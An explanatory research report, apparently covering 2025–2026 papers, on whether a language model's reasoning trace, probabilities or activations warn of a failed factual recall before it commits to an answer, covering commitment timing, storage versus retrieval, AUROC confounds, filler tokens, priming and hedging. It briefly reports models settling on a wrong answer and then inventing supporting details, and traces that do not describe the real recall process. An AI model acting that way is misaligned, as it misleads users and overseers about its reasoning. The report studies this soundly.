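# Can a language model's reasoning reveal a failed factual recall before it commits to an answer?

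## How factual recall fails, and how a warning signal is tested

Large language models answer many factual questions from memory, using facts they learned while adjusting billions of numerical parameters to predict text. Researchers test this ability, called parametric recall, with closed-book questions, which have one correct answer and must be answered without a search tool. Recall often fails, and the wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. Many current models also write some text before they answer, even when the question asks only for a name or a date. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether that text, or the probabilities and internal activations behind it, shows signs of an error early enough to act on them.

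A question about the American chemist Mary Engle Pennington shows the stages. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model whose reasoning mode users can turn on or off, what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted her. The model answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on. Its reasoning had almost nothing to do with the date. It restated the question and planned a web search, although the model had no search tool.

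That intermediate text is the *reasoning trace*, which developers also call the model's thinking or chain of thought. A *candidate* is a possible answer named in the trace, whether or not the model adopts it. *Commitment* is the point after which the model's answer no longer changes, whether or not the text has stated it. A *failed recall* is any wrong answer to a factual question. A *warning signal* is any measurement, taken before the final answer, that researchers use to predict a failed recall.

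Commitment is invisible in the text, so researchers need a way to locate it. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut the trace off at successive points and made the model answer from what it had written so far. A more formal definition, for questions with a fixed set of permitted answers, comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* At every token (the word or word fragment that a model writes in one step) they computed how probable each permitted answer would be if it came next. For a yes/no question this reduces to one number, the log-odds

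$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}).$$

The commitment time is the first token at which the leading answer matches the model's eventual answer, the size of δ reaches a threshold, and the leading answer no longer changes before the answer appears. The main threshold was 2, at which the leading answer has about 88% of the probability.

Other definitions are similar to this one. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) places commitment at the step after which the probability of the final answer barely changes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) requires the forced answer to be *correct* at every later checkpoint, so a trace that settles firmly on a wrong answer counts as uncommitted. That is reasonable for studying how models reach right answers but unsuitable for studying failed recall, because models can settle on wrong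 answers early. Zhang and colleagues recorded eight such runs in a task that compared two sums. All these definitions can be applied only in hindsight, because locating commitment requires the end of the trace, which is not available to a warning system running live.

### Retrieval failure and missing knowledge

In the Pennington case, the same parameters produced both 2019 and 2018, which suggests a *retrieval failure*, where the model has stored a fact but does not produce it when asked. The alternative is *missing knowledge*, where the model never stored the fact. One corrected year is weak evidence either way, since a model may guess between neighbouring years. Distinguishing the two requires a separate test of whether the model stored the fact.

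Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test storage, the researchers gave the model the opening of the article, cut just before Paterson's name, and had it finish the sentence. They did this because they expected a model that had absorbed the passage to be able to continue it under conditions close to those of training. A second storage task keeps the passage but ends with an explicit question, because models tuned for conversation sometimes continue a text plausibly without stating the fact. Reasoning is off in both tasks to make it harder for the model to infer the answer from other information.

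The questions that test recall leave out the passage. Two ask for the bassist, one in wording close to the article and one in everyday wording. Two more give Paterson's name and ask for the band. Multiple-choice versions of these four complete the set of ten.

Each model answered every question eight times. A question's grade is *c*/(*c* + *i*), where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct and unclassifiable answers don't count. A grade above 0.5 is a pass. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either storage task, and as known only if it passes all four recall questions. Running the recall questions with and without reasoning then sorts facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested.

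| Profile | Stored? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

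The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they still failed to recall between about a quarter and a third of them, and even with reasoning they failed to recall 11–12%. Increasing model size mostly fixes the other problem, facts that were never stored. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the one-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Recall failures rose from 13% of all facts to about 32%, but only because the larger model had stored so many more. As a share of stored facts, recall failures fell from about 90% to about 41%.

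In models trained to reason, turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, but less than 20% of the unstored ones. This gap is the study's best evidence that its storage test detects a real difference between facts, since a random sorting would not predict where reasoning helps.

Results on reverse questions support the same conclusion. GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 82.9% of its stored facts and both reverse questions for 74%. In multiple choice this disadvantage disappeared. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both types. So a model may pick out Love and Money from a list of bands yet fail to name it unprompted, much as people often recognise an answer they could not produce.

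The headline figures should be read with some care. The test deliberately requires only one success in two for storage but four in four for recall, which widens the gap between them. GPT-5 passed all four recall questions for only about 65% of its stored facts, well below its rate in either direction alone. In the larger models, with reasoning off, 40–50% of the facts that counted as unknown failed only in reverse, so someone who asks a question in the usual direction will meet fewer retrieval failures than the totals suggest. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses nearly the opposite rule, treating knowledge as accessible if any equivalent phrasing or decoding setting produces the right answer. A fact that a model gets right in three phrasings out of four is accessible under that rule but a recall failure in WikiProfile.

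Another possible objection is that, in the storage test, a hundred words of context might let a model guess the missing name. The researchers chose names that the passage does not give away, and the one-billion-parameter model passed on only 14% of the facts, so the passages are not easy to complete from context alone. Larger models guess better, though, and some of the 95–98% may be guesswork. The pass mark matters less, because storage in the strongest models stays nearly complete even at 0.99.

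All 13 models date from 2025, and newer generations have since replaced the strongest of them. Later papers study parts of the same problem with other methods. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions that each have several documented answers, and counted recall as complete only when a model gave all of them. The best model, Kimi K3, did so on 52.38% of questions. Reasoning raised the rate by 13.99 percentage points for GPT-5.6-Sol, so it still helps in a model newer than the 2025 ones, although this benchmark does not separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but could not reach. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested 16 older open models and corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors just by supplying the first token of the right answer.

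Two studies suggest that further training can change a model's access to facts without changing which facts it stores. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers, made rare correct answers reliable without teaching the model new facts. This works only when the model already produces the right answer at least occasionally. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that training a model on a specialist domain lowered its exact-match score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA from 65.03 to 43.95, while its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady or rose slightly. The two kinds of benchmark cover different facts, so this comparison alone cannot show that the model still stored the trivia answers it no longer gave.

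Most research on warning signals doesn't make this distinction. It records whether the answer was right or wrong, so it measures failed recall from either cause.

### AUROC and the difficulty confound

Suppose a signal gives every answer a warning score, which is higher when an error looks more likely. The usual measure of the signal's quality is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. One advantage of AUROC is that it doesn't require choosing a score above which to warn.

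It also has a weakness that affects nearly all work in this field. For example, a model might attempt two questions ten times each. It gets the easy question right nine times, and the signal scores all ten attempts 0.2. It gets the hard question right once, and the signal scores all ten attempts 0.8. Together, the ten wrong answers and ten right ones form 100 pairs to compare, each with one wrong answer and one right one.

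| Wrong answer from | Right answer from | Pairs | Higher warning score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard question (0.8) | easy question (0.2) | 9 × 9 = 81 | wrong answer | 81 |
| hard question (0.8) | hard question (0.8) | 9 × 1 = 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| easy question (0.2) | easy question (0.2) | 1 × 9 = 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| easy question (0.2) | hard question (0.8) | 1 × 1 = 1 | right answer | 0 |

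The credit comes to 90 out of 100, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. But within each question every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. The signal separates the two questions perfectly but doesn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones on the same question. Its scores could have come from the question alone, before the model wrote anything.

A *within-question comparison* removes this difficulty confound by comparing right attempts only with wrong attempts at the same question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with the same arithmetic and then measure the effect in five open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Their signal was a form of token certainty, the gap between the most probable next token and the twentieth, averaged over the whole response. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, but for pairs from the same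 question it was 0.583. This weakness had little effect on the pooled number because, on average, 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions. In any benchmark with many questions, a random wrong answer and a random right answer will almost never come from the same question.

The same confound affects factual question answering as well as reasoning problems. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) compared three detectors that read a model's internal activations. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The AUROC of one detector, HARP, fell from 0.775 when answers were pooled across questions to 0.678 within questions. Their own detector fell less, from 0.878 to 0.821, so some of what it detects is specific to the particular attempt. Neither detector's AUROC fell on a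 second dataset, but each question there came with a passage containing the answer, so it tested reading more than recall. Methods that give every answer to a question the same score, such as those that measure disagreement among sampled answers, necessarily get 0.5 within questions.

Sharma and colleagues found a related leak in how researchers split their data. If a detector is trained on some answers to a question and tested on others, it can learn which questions the model tends to get wrong. On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, HARP scored 0.810 with this kind of split and 0.677 when no question appeared in both sets.

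Much of the difficulty in recalling single facts comes from rarity. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the WikiProfile facts from the least-visited fifth of pages, against 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, against 84.6% of those from the most-visited. A signal that responded only to obscure names would therefore predict failed recall fairly well, and would even predict failures to retrieve stored facts, without detecting anything about the recall attempt itself.

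Within-question comparison also has a blind spot, because it needs questions with at least one right and one wrong attempt. A model will seldom get a fact right if it never stored it, so the comparison mostly leaves out missing knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B gave at least one correct answer in ten attempts on only 360 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions. The selection also affects what counts as a fair comparison. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with mixed results, their signal's ability to rank questions by difficulty fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its advantage over the within-question figure of 0.615 was no longer statistically clear. A study of warning signals needs both a pooled and a within-question figure, because a signal can score well on the first by recognising hard questions, and the second covers only facts that the model sometimes recalls.

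### What a useful warning signal must do

The first test of a warning signal is whether it appears before the model commits to an answer. A later signal can still keep a wrong answer from reaching the user, but it can't redirect the reasoning that produced the answer. The detectors that Sharma and colleagues compared use activations from the answer as the model writes it, so this report counts them as error detectors, not warnings.

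The signal should also improve on what question difficulty and trace length already predict. Difficulty can help decide whether to run a web search, but if a signal captures only difficulty, there is no need to wait for the reasoning trace. Length needs its own control because it can change accuracy by itself. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with a repeated meaningless phrase, performance on one set of factual questions improved as the filler grew to about 2,000 tokens, then declined. Longer traces also have more room for expressions of doubt and rival candidate answers, so a raw count of either may just be measuring length. A convincing test would first predict errors from the question and the trace length, then check whether adding the signal improves the prediction, preferably among attempts at the same question.

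Ideally the signal would also distinguish retrieval failure from missing knowledge, because the remedies differ. More reasoning often recovers a stored fact, but it seldom helps when the fact isn't stored, and the model would do better to search or decline to answer. A single AUROC doesn't measure whether the signal makes this distinction. It can also mislead in comparisons between models because, as *The Detectability Gap* (2026) points out, it is an average of the AUROCs for each kind of wrong answer, weighted by how common each kind is.

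The WikiProfile shares show how much this could matter. For example, a signal might have an AUROC of 0.9 for missing knowledge and 0.6 for retrieval failure. If the shares of unknown facts are used as estimates of the shares of wrong answers, the signal's overall AUROC would be 0.86 in Gemma 3 1B, where missing knowledge accounts for about 87% of the facts that remain unknown even with reasoning. In Gemini 3 Pro, where the proportions are reversed, it would be 0.64. Good results on a small model may therefore not carry over to a large one, even if the signal detects each kind of failure equally well in both.

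## What reasoning does when a model searches for a fact

Reasoning helps a model recall facts such as the year of Pennington's induction, even though the year can't be worked out step by step like the answer to a mathematics problem. How it helps affects what a warning signal could detect. A failing search might show in the reasoning trace if the model reaches the answer by recalling related facts there, but it might not show in the wording if the text merely gives the model room for more computation.

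Gekhman and colleagues studied how reasoning affects factual recall in three models that can answer with reasoning on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Both modes use the same parameters, so stored knowledge cannot explain a difference in accuracy between them. The researchers used two sets of 1,000 questions. SimpleQA-Verified is a corrected selection from a benchmark of hard factual questions. EntityQuestions contains questions built from templates, and the researchers chose four templates, which ask for a product's maker, a musician's label, a book's author or a person's spouse.

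Their main measure was *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a question is correct. If a model gives *n* answers to a question and *c* of them are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* answers drawn from the *n* are all wrong. At *k* = 1 the formula gives ordinary accuracy. If a model gets a question right twice in 100 attempts, its pass@1 is 0.02, but its pass@50 is about 0.75. A model can therefore score well at large *k* on questions it rarely answers correctly.

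Reasoning raised pass@k in all three models on both question sets, and the gap often widened as *k* grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of *k*. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers likelier, the gap should shrink as *k* grows, since enough attempts without reasoning would produce the same answers. *Beyond Reasoning* reports that pattern after reinforcement learning on direct answers. One or two attempts did as well as 16 or 32 had before training, but the difference had narrowed substantially by 256 attempts. Reasoning seems to also reach answers that the same model almost never gives directly.

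Reasoning also raised ordinary accuracy, which more varied guesses alone wouldn't explain. Variety could help when a model gets many attempts, because a hundred different guesses at a year will often include the right one. Calderon and colleagues also found that, with reasoning on, models trained to reason gave the correct answer in a larger share of attempts at the same question.

The benefit of reasoning also doesn't seem to come from breaking hard questions into parts. About 90% of SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on the multi-step questions, though there were too few of these for a precise comparison.

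### Extra computation

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can use the results of earlier ones. Writing more tokens before the answer therefore lets the model do more computation, whatever those tokens are. Gekhman and colleagues call this the computational buffer effect.

To test this, the researchers replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original trace, and had the model answer again. Accuracy rose from 0.206 with reasoning off to 0.262 with the repeated phrase on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

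This result could have come from the mode rather than the computation, since training might have made the model better at answering with reasoning switched on. To check, the researchers ran a control in the same mode with the phrase written only once. The model did consistently worse than with the full-length filler. In the Pennington case, it gave the correct year only with the full-length filler.

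With its real traces, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions. By this rough comparison, filler accounted for about three quarters of the gain in ordinary accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified and somewhat more on EntityQuestions. Filler had a lower pass@k than real reasoning at every length, so the content of the trace may matter most for answers the model rarely produces. Performance on SimpleQA-Verified also declined when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

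Real reasoning has a similar limit. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, the benchmark behind SimpleQA-Verified, rose from 20.1% with minimal reasoning to 41.4% with traces averaging about 480 tokens. A combined score for accuracy and willingness to answer then stayed at about 52% when the traces were made ten times longer. Qwen3-8B scored 3.8% on the same benchmark without reasoning and 3.3% with it.

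Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit on what reasoning can add. Let *c* be the question, *A* the correct answer, *p̂* the trained model, *T* everything it writes and *R̂* its final answer. Then

$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \le I(A;T \mid c) \le I(A;\hat p \mid c),$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The final answer cannot carry more information about the truth than the model's parameters already contain. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which the model cannot infer from other facts. For such facts, reasoning can repair a retrieval failure but cannot make up for missing knowledge, which agrees with the WikiProfile results.

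The ability to use filler is fairly new. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), models learned, with difficulty, to solve two algorithmic problems using rows of dots in place of reasoning. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, models released before 2024 could not use filler this way, but filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on a set of mathematics problems from 45% to 51%.

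*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, on questions that add a number to a recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. The model had to answer without written reasoning. Placing filler (dots or a counting sequence) between the question and the answer raised its accuracy from 54% to about 72%. Researchers can partly see what happens inside the model during this filler.

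The researchers then applied the model's own output step to its activations at each dot, to see which words or numbers they made most likely. When a question added two facts, the first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones, with the sum just before the answer. To check that the model used this content, they copied the stored activations at the dots from one question to another. With 100 dots, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second.

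These questions combine recall with arithmetic, so they don't isolate recall. When the model got a two-fact sum wrong, both facts usually appeared at the dots and only the sum was missing, so the filler may have helped more with adding than with remembering. Gekhman and colleagues used questions that avoid this problem, but they did not examine Gemini's activations. Together, the two studies are good evidence that a model can do useful work on a factual question without showing any of that work in its visible text.

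### Factual priming

In real reasoning traces, models seldom derive an answer step by step. Gekhman and colleagues found that models tend to list candidates, plan searches or recall related facts. The researchers suspected that recalling related facts itself helps a model reach the answer, much as thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier for a person to recall. They call this *factual priming*.

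This is hard to test because a trace often states the answer, and a model that reads its own answer will repeat it. The researchers used other model calls to extract the facts from each trace and drop any that only repeated the question. They then removed every statement that presented the correct answer or the model's own answer as the solution, and gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off. To control for the extra text, they gave it an uninformative sentence repeated to the same length.

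The facts did considerably better than the control and recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. Using the list of facts as the trace, with reasoning on, worked even better. On EntityQuestions, this second method matched full reasoning with far less text.

One of their questions was who the tenth king of Nepal was. With reasoning off, the model wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed ten kings in its trace and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the other facts from the trace with reasoning off. It again answered correctly. When they replaced those facts with meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king.

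This is an unusually favourable case, because a list of nine kings leads more naturally to the tenth than a few facts about an author's life lead to a spouse's name. The averages across both question sets are better evidence, although the filter kept facts that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, and such a mention might have been enough of a hint. When the researchers used a stricter filter that removed every fact containing the answer, the benefit shrank but stayed well above the control.

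Later work has used the same idea in training. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question and a few retrieved facts, none of which contained the answer, and trained it to write additional linking facts. A separate model, whose parameters stayed fixed, then answered from the enlarged set. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 40.9% on HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, and from 51.6% to 54.0% on the simpler questions of TriviaQA. The added facts helped on both, but much of the larger gain on HotpotQA may come from supplying the steps of a deduction.

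### False intermediate facts as a warning signal

Priming is risky because the model may recall the related facts wrongly, so a false fact in the trace might predict a wrong answer.

Gekhman and colleagues collected 100 traces for each question and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every extracted fact with a web search. They excluded traces that contained no facts and traces with facts that the search could not confirm or refute. On SimpleQA-Verified, traces with only correct facts led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

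These figures pool all the questions, so question difficulty could confound them. Obscure subjects produce both false facts and wrong answers. The checking method may make this worse, because its instructions were to count a fact as false if the search found no evidence for it, so a true but obscure fact could be marked false. The researchers checked 20 of the verdicts by hand and found them all accurate, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

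Their within-question comparison used only questions with at least ten traces that contained a false fact and ten that didn't. For each question, they plotted the success rate of traces with a false fact against that of traces without one. If false facts made no difference, a fitted line would have a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, so the effect is smaller than the pooled figures suggest but still present.

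Even this may overstate the effect. A success rate based on as few as ten traces is noisy, and noise in the variable on the horizontal axis lowers a fitted slope even where there is no real effect. A simulation in the same study avoids that problem by calculating how often the model would be right if it drew its answer to each question only from traces of a certain kind. The table compares the results with the pooled figures, as percentages of correct answers.

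| Traces counted | Averaging | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only correct facts | all traces pooled | 41.4 | 71.1 |
| At least one false fact | all traces pooled | 26.4 | 32.2 |
| Any trace | each question equally | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Any trace that recalls facts | each question equally | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Only correct facts | each question equally | 31.3 | 59.8 |

The accuracy of traces with only correct facts drops from 41.4% to 31.3% when every question counts equally. Such traces are evidently more common on easy questions, which explains much of their advantage in the pooled data. Choosing them still raises accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified by 3.4 points over choosing a trace at random, but 2.3 of those points come from choosing traces that recall any facts. Checking whether the facts are true adds only 1.1 points there and 1.4 on EntityQuestions. Whether a trace recalls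 any facts may therefore be about as informative as whether those facts are correct, and it can be determined without a search.

False intermediate facts predict failed recall, but detecting them requires an outside fact-checker. Without one, the model would have to check each fact against the same memory that may have produced the error. And a system that can search the web for every intermediate fact could usually search for the answer itself.

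Gekhman and colleagues also did not record whether the false facts came before or after the model committed to an answer. A model may settle on a wrong answer and then invent details to support it, as Zhao and colleagues observed in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In that case, detecting the false details would come too late to prevent the error.

### Better recall without better-looking reasoning

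If recalling related facts helps, training might teach models to do it more often. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall by an average of 0.8 points across four reasoning models and two sets of factual questions, but helped only one of the four models on mathematics. They concluded that models trained mainly on mathematics and code don't reason about stored facts as well as they could.

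They then trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on the answer and its format, not on the content of the trace. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, counting an answer as correct if it contained the right name. It reached only 63.8% when the model was instead trained to imitate its own successful traces. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries not used in the training, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. On SimpleQA it moved from 3.5% to 4.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

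Ma and Hewitt found no consistent improvement in the traces. The average trace on TriviaQA grew slightly, from 94 tokens to 107, but the trained model often named the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on Abdul Hamid. The trained model's entire trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." The training may have improved recall more than reasoning. That would agree with *Beyond Reasoning*, where a similar reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on Natural Questions from 21.4% to 34.1% without any trace.

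Traces were longer for wrong answers than for right ones. Before training, the model's traces on TriviaQA averaged 41 tokens when it recalled the answer and 174 when it didn't. On SimpleQA the averages were 78 and 126. Ma and Hewitt did not compare attempts at the same question, so a long trace may only indicate that a question is hard.

This evidence suggests that a reasoning trace can help a model recall a fact without describing the search. "Let me think." contains no information about Mary Engle Pennington, yet repeating it helped the model find her year. Training rewards traces that lead to right answers, whether or not they accurately describe how the recall is going. A trace could still contain a warning that recall is failing, but the fact that traces help recall is not evidence that they contain such warnings.

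Two of Ma and Hewitt's examples show that the confidence expressed in a model's reasoning can be a misleading sign of whether its answer is right, though they don't show how often this happens. When asked which country has the Manuel M. Torres Dam as its largest hydroelectric plant, the trained model suggested Mexico, considered Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia, and then returned to Mexico, which was right. The original model, asked to name Canada's first woman prime minister, stated without hesitation that there had never been one, but the correct answer is Kim Campbell.

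## Hedging and stated confidence

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that marks doubt, such as "maybe" or "I am not sure". Hedges are the easiest warning signal to look for because counting them requires only the reasoning trace, not the model's probabilities or activations. Researchers have measured doubt in four ways: using a fixed list of words, using a vocabulary learned separately for each model, having a second model judge how certain the text sounds, and asking the original model for a confidence number.

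### Measuring doubt in text

Counting hedges with a fixed list of words takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it ignores context. Suppose a model has to say when a bridge opened and writes: "The bridge opened in May 1932, but the railway across it came later. The question is about the bridge, so 1932." If the list includes "may" and "but", this trace counts as having two hedges, even though "May" is a month and "but" contrasts two facts, so neither expresses doubt. Another trace might read: "1932. No, that was the tunnel. 1934." Here the model changes its answer, but no word in the trace matches the list.

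Published marker tables contain similar mistakes. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists uncertainty markers for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a set of science questions. The list includes "because" and "can", both with the same probability as "pretty clear" (0.355).

Even a genuine hedge doesn't correspond to a fixed level of confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) studied the answers of 13 models on 11 datasets. It estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more responses and taking the share that didn't contradict it, then averaged this confidence over all the sentences that contained a given hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the ranking of hedges by confidence had a correlation of 0.88 across datasets, but only 0.27 when the "no hedge" category was left out. Most of the consistency across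 datasets came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, so it may be unwise to read much into a model's choice of "perhaps" over "probably".

A judge model can take context into account. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash a definition of an uncertainty marker and had it extract every one from a trace. The result still depends on the definition, as it does with human raters. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two raters sorted final answers into three levels of certainty. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.498 at first, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 1 after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again.

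### SelfDoubt

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, learned a vocabulary for each model and counted hedges and checking phrases, such as "let me check". They reasoned that a doubt is less worrying if the model then checks it.

To find the phrases, the researchers asked four models for 50 words that people use when uncertain and 50 that people use when testing an answer. Each model wrote each list five times. The researchers kept a word if at least three of the four models included it in at least three of their five lists. They then turned the words into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and kept the ten words of each kind closest to their group's average. The hedges included "possibly", "maybe" and "reportedly", and the checking words included "recheck" and "prove".

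Next they collected 90 traces from each model under test, without needing to know which answers were right. They took every phrase of one to three words that occurred in at least nine of the traces and gave each phrase *g* the score

$$\Delta(g) = \cos(g, c_{\text{verify}}) - \cos(g, c_{\text{hedge}}),$$

where cos is the similarity of two embeddings and each *c* is the average of one group of starting words. Phrases with clearly positive scores joined the model's checking vocabulary, and those with clearly negative scores joined its hedges. The researchers dropped the rest. This second step made a difference for some models. When they used only the starting words for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one benchmark, the AUROC of their signal fell from 0.834 to 0.700.

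That signal is the hedge-to-verify ratio. For a trace *T* with *h* hedges and *v* checking phrases, it is

$$\text{HVR}(T) = \frac{h(T)}{v(T)+1}.$$

A trace with three hedges scores 3 if it has no checking phrases and 1 if it has two. A trace without hedges scores 0, regardless of how many checking phrases it has.

The full SelfDoubt score adds the confidence *V* that the model states as a percentage:

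$$s = z(-\text{HVR}) + z(V),$$

where *z* converts each value to its number of standard deviations above the average. The model states its confidence after its answer, so only the ratio could serve as a warning signal in this report's sense. Even the ratio needs the whole trace, and the model may commit well before the end of it.

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on BBH (varied, hard reasoning tasks), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions from many subjects). None of these benchmarks isolates the recall of single facts. Three of the rival methods sample ten responses and measure how much they differ. The best known, semantic entropy, groups the responses by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups.

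| Method | Responses needed | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SelfDoubt (ratio plus stated confidence) | 1 | 0.790 |
| Trace length plus stated confidence | 1 | 0.775 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 1 | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.745 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.741 |
| Trace length | 1 | 0.696 |
| Semantic volume | 10 | 0.651 |
| Geometric uncertainty | 10 | 0.636 |

SelfDoubt clearly outperformed semantic entropy with about a tenth of the compute. Its overall lead over a combination of trace length and stated confidence was too small to distinguish from chance. The lead was larger, 0.798 against 0.766, for the four open models that show their full traces. The combination did slightly better for the three commercial models, which show only summaries of their reasoning.

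Of the 1,384 traces without a hedge, 1,330 (96.1%) led to the right answer. Such traces made up 25.4% of the total, but the share ranged from 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini produced only seven, and four of those led to the right answer.

One person re-examined the 54 apparent errors and judged only eight to be genuine, attributing the rest to faulty answer keys, grading mistakes or ambiguous questions. That would raise the figure from 96.1% to 99.4%. But the reviewer didn't check the 1,330 answers marked right, so the audit could only raise the figure, and the lower one is safer to use.

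The researchers scored one trace per model for each question, so they could not compare a model's traces on the same question. Question difficulty and trace length may explain part of the result. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives some evidence that hedging is linked to wrong answers even when difficulty and length are accounted for. It found 0.435 more hedges per thousand characters in wrong attempts at abstract grid puzzles than in right ones, after controlling for the individual item, the model and the length of the trace. On a second reasoning task, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

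### Hedging about facts

Sadi and colleagues studied whether models hedge when they get facts wrong. They gave five open models 142 questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out what the question was about. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers turned reasoning off in two models and set it to the lowest level in the other three, and coded only the final answers.

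Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a difference that remained after the researchers allowed for differences between questions and between models. But the researchers' three-level code for stated certainty distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. When the subject was removed from a question, models that answered had to guess what was meant, yet they hedged only 27.3% of their wrong answers, compared with 22.3% for complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

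The 75.3% figure depends on a narrow definition of a hedge. The coding scheme put words such as "likely" in a middle category along with plain statements, so some answers counted as unhedged contained a mild qualification. The share also varied by model, from 60.8% of wrong answers for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) gives similar figures for two models' "as far as I know" claims. The table compares these studies with SelfDoubt, using published percentages and others calculated from them.

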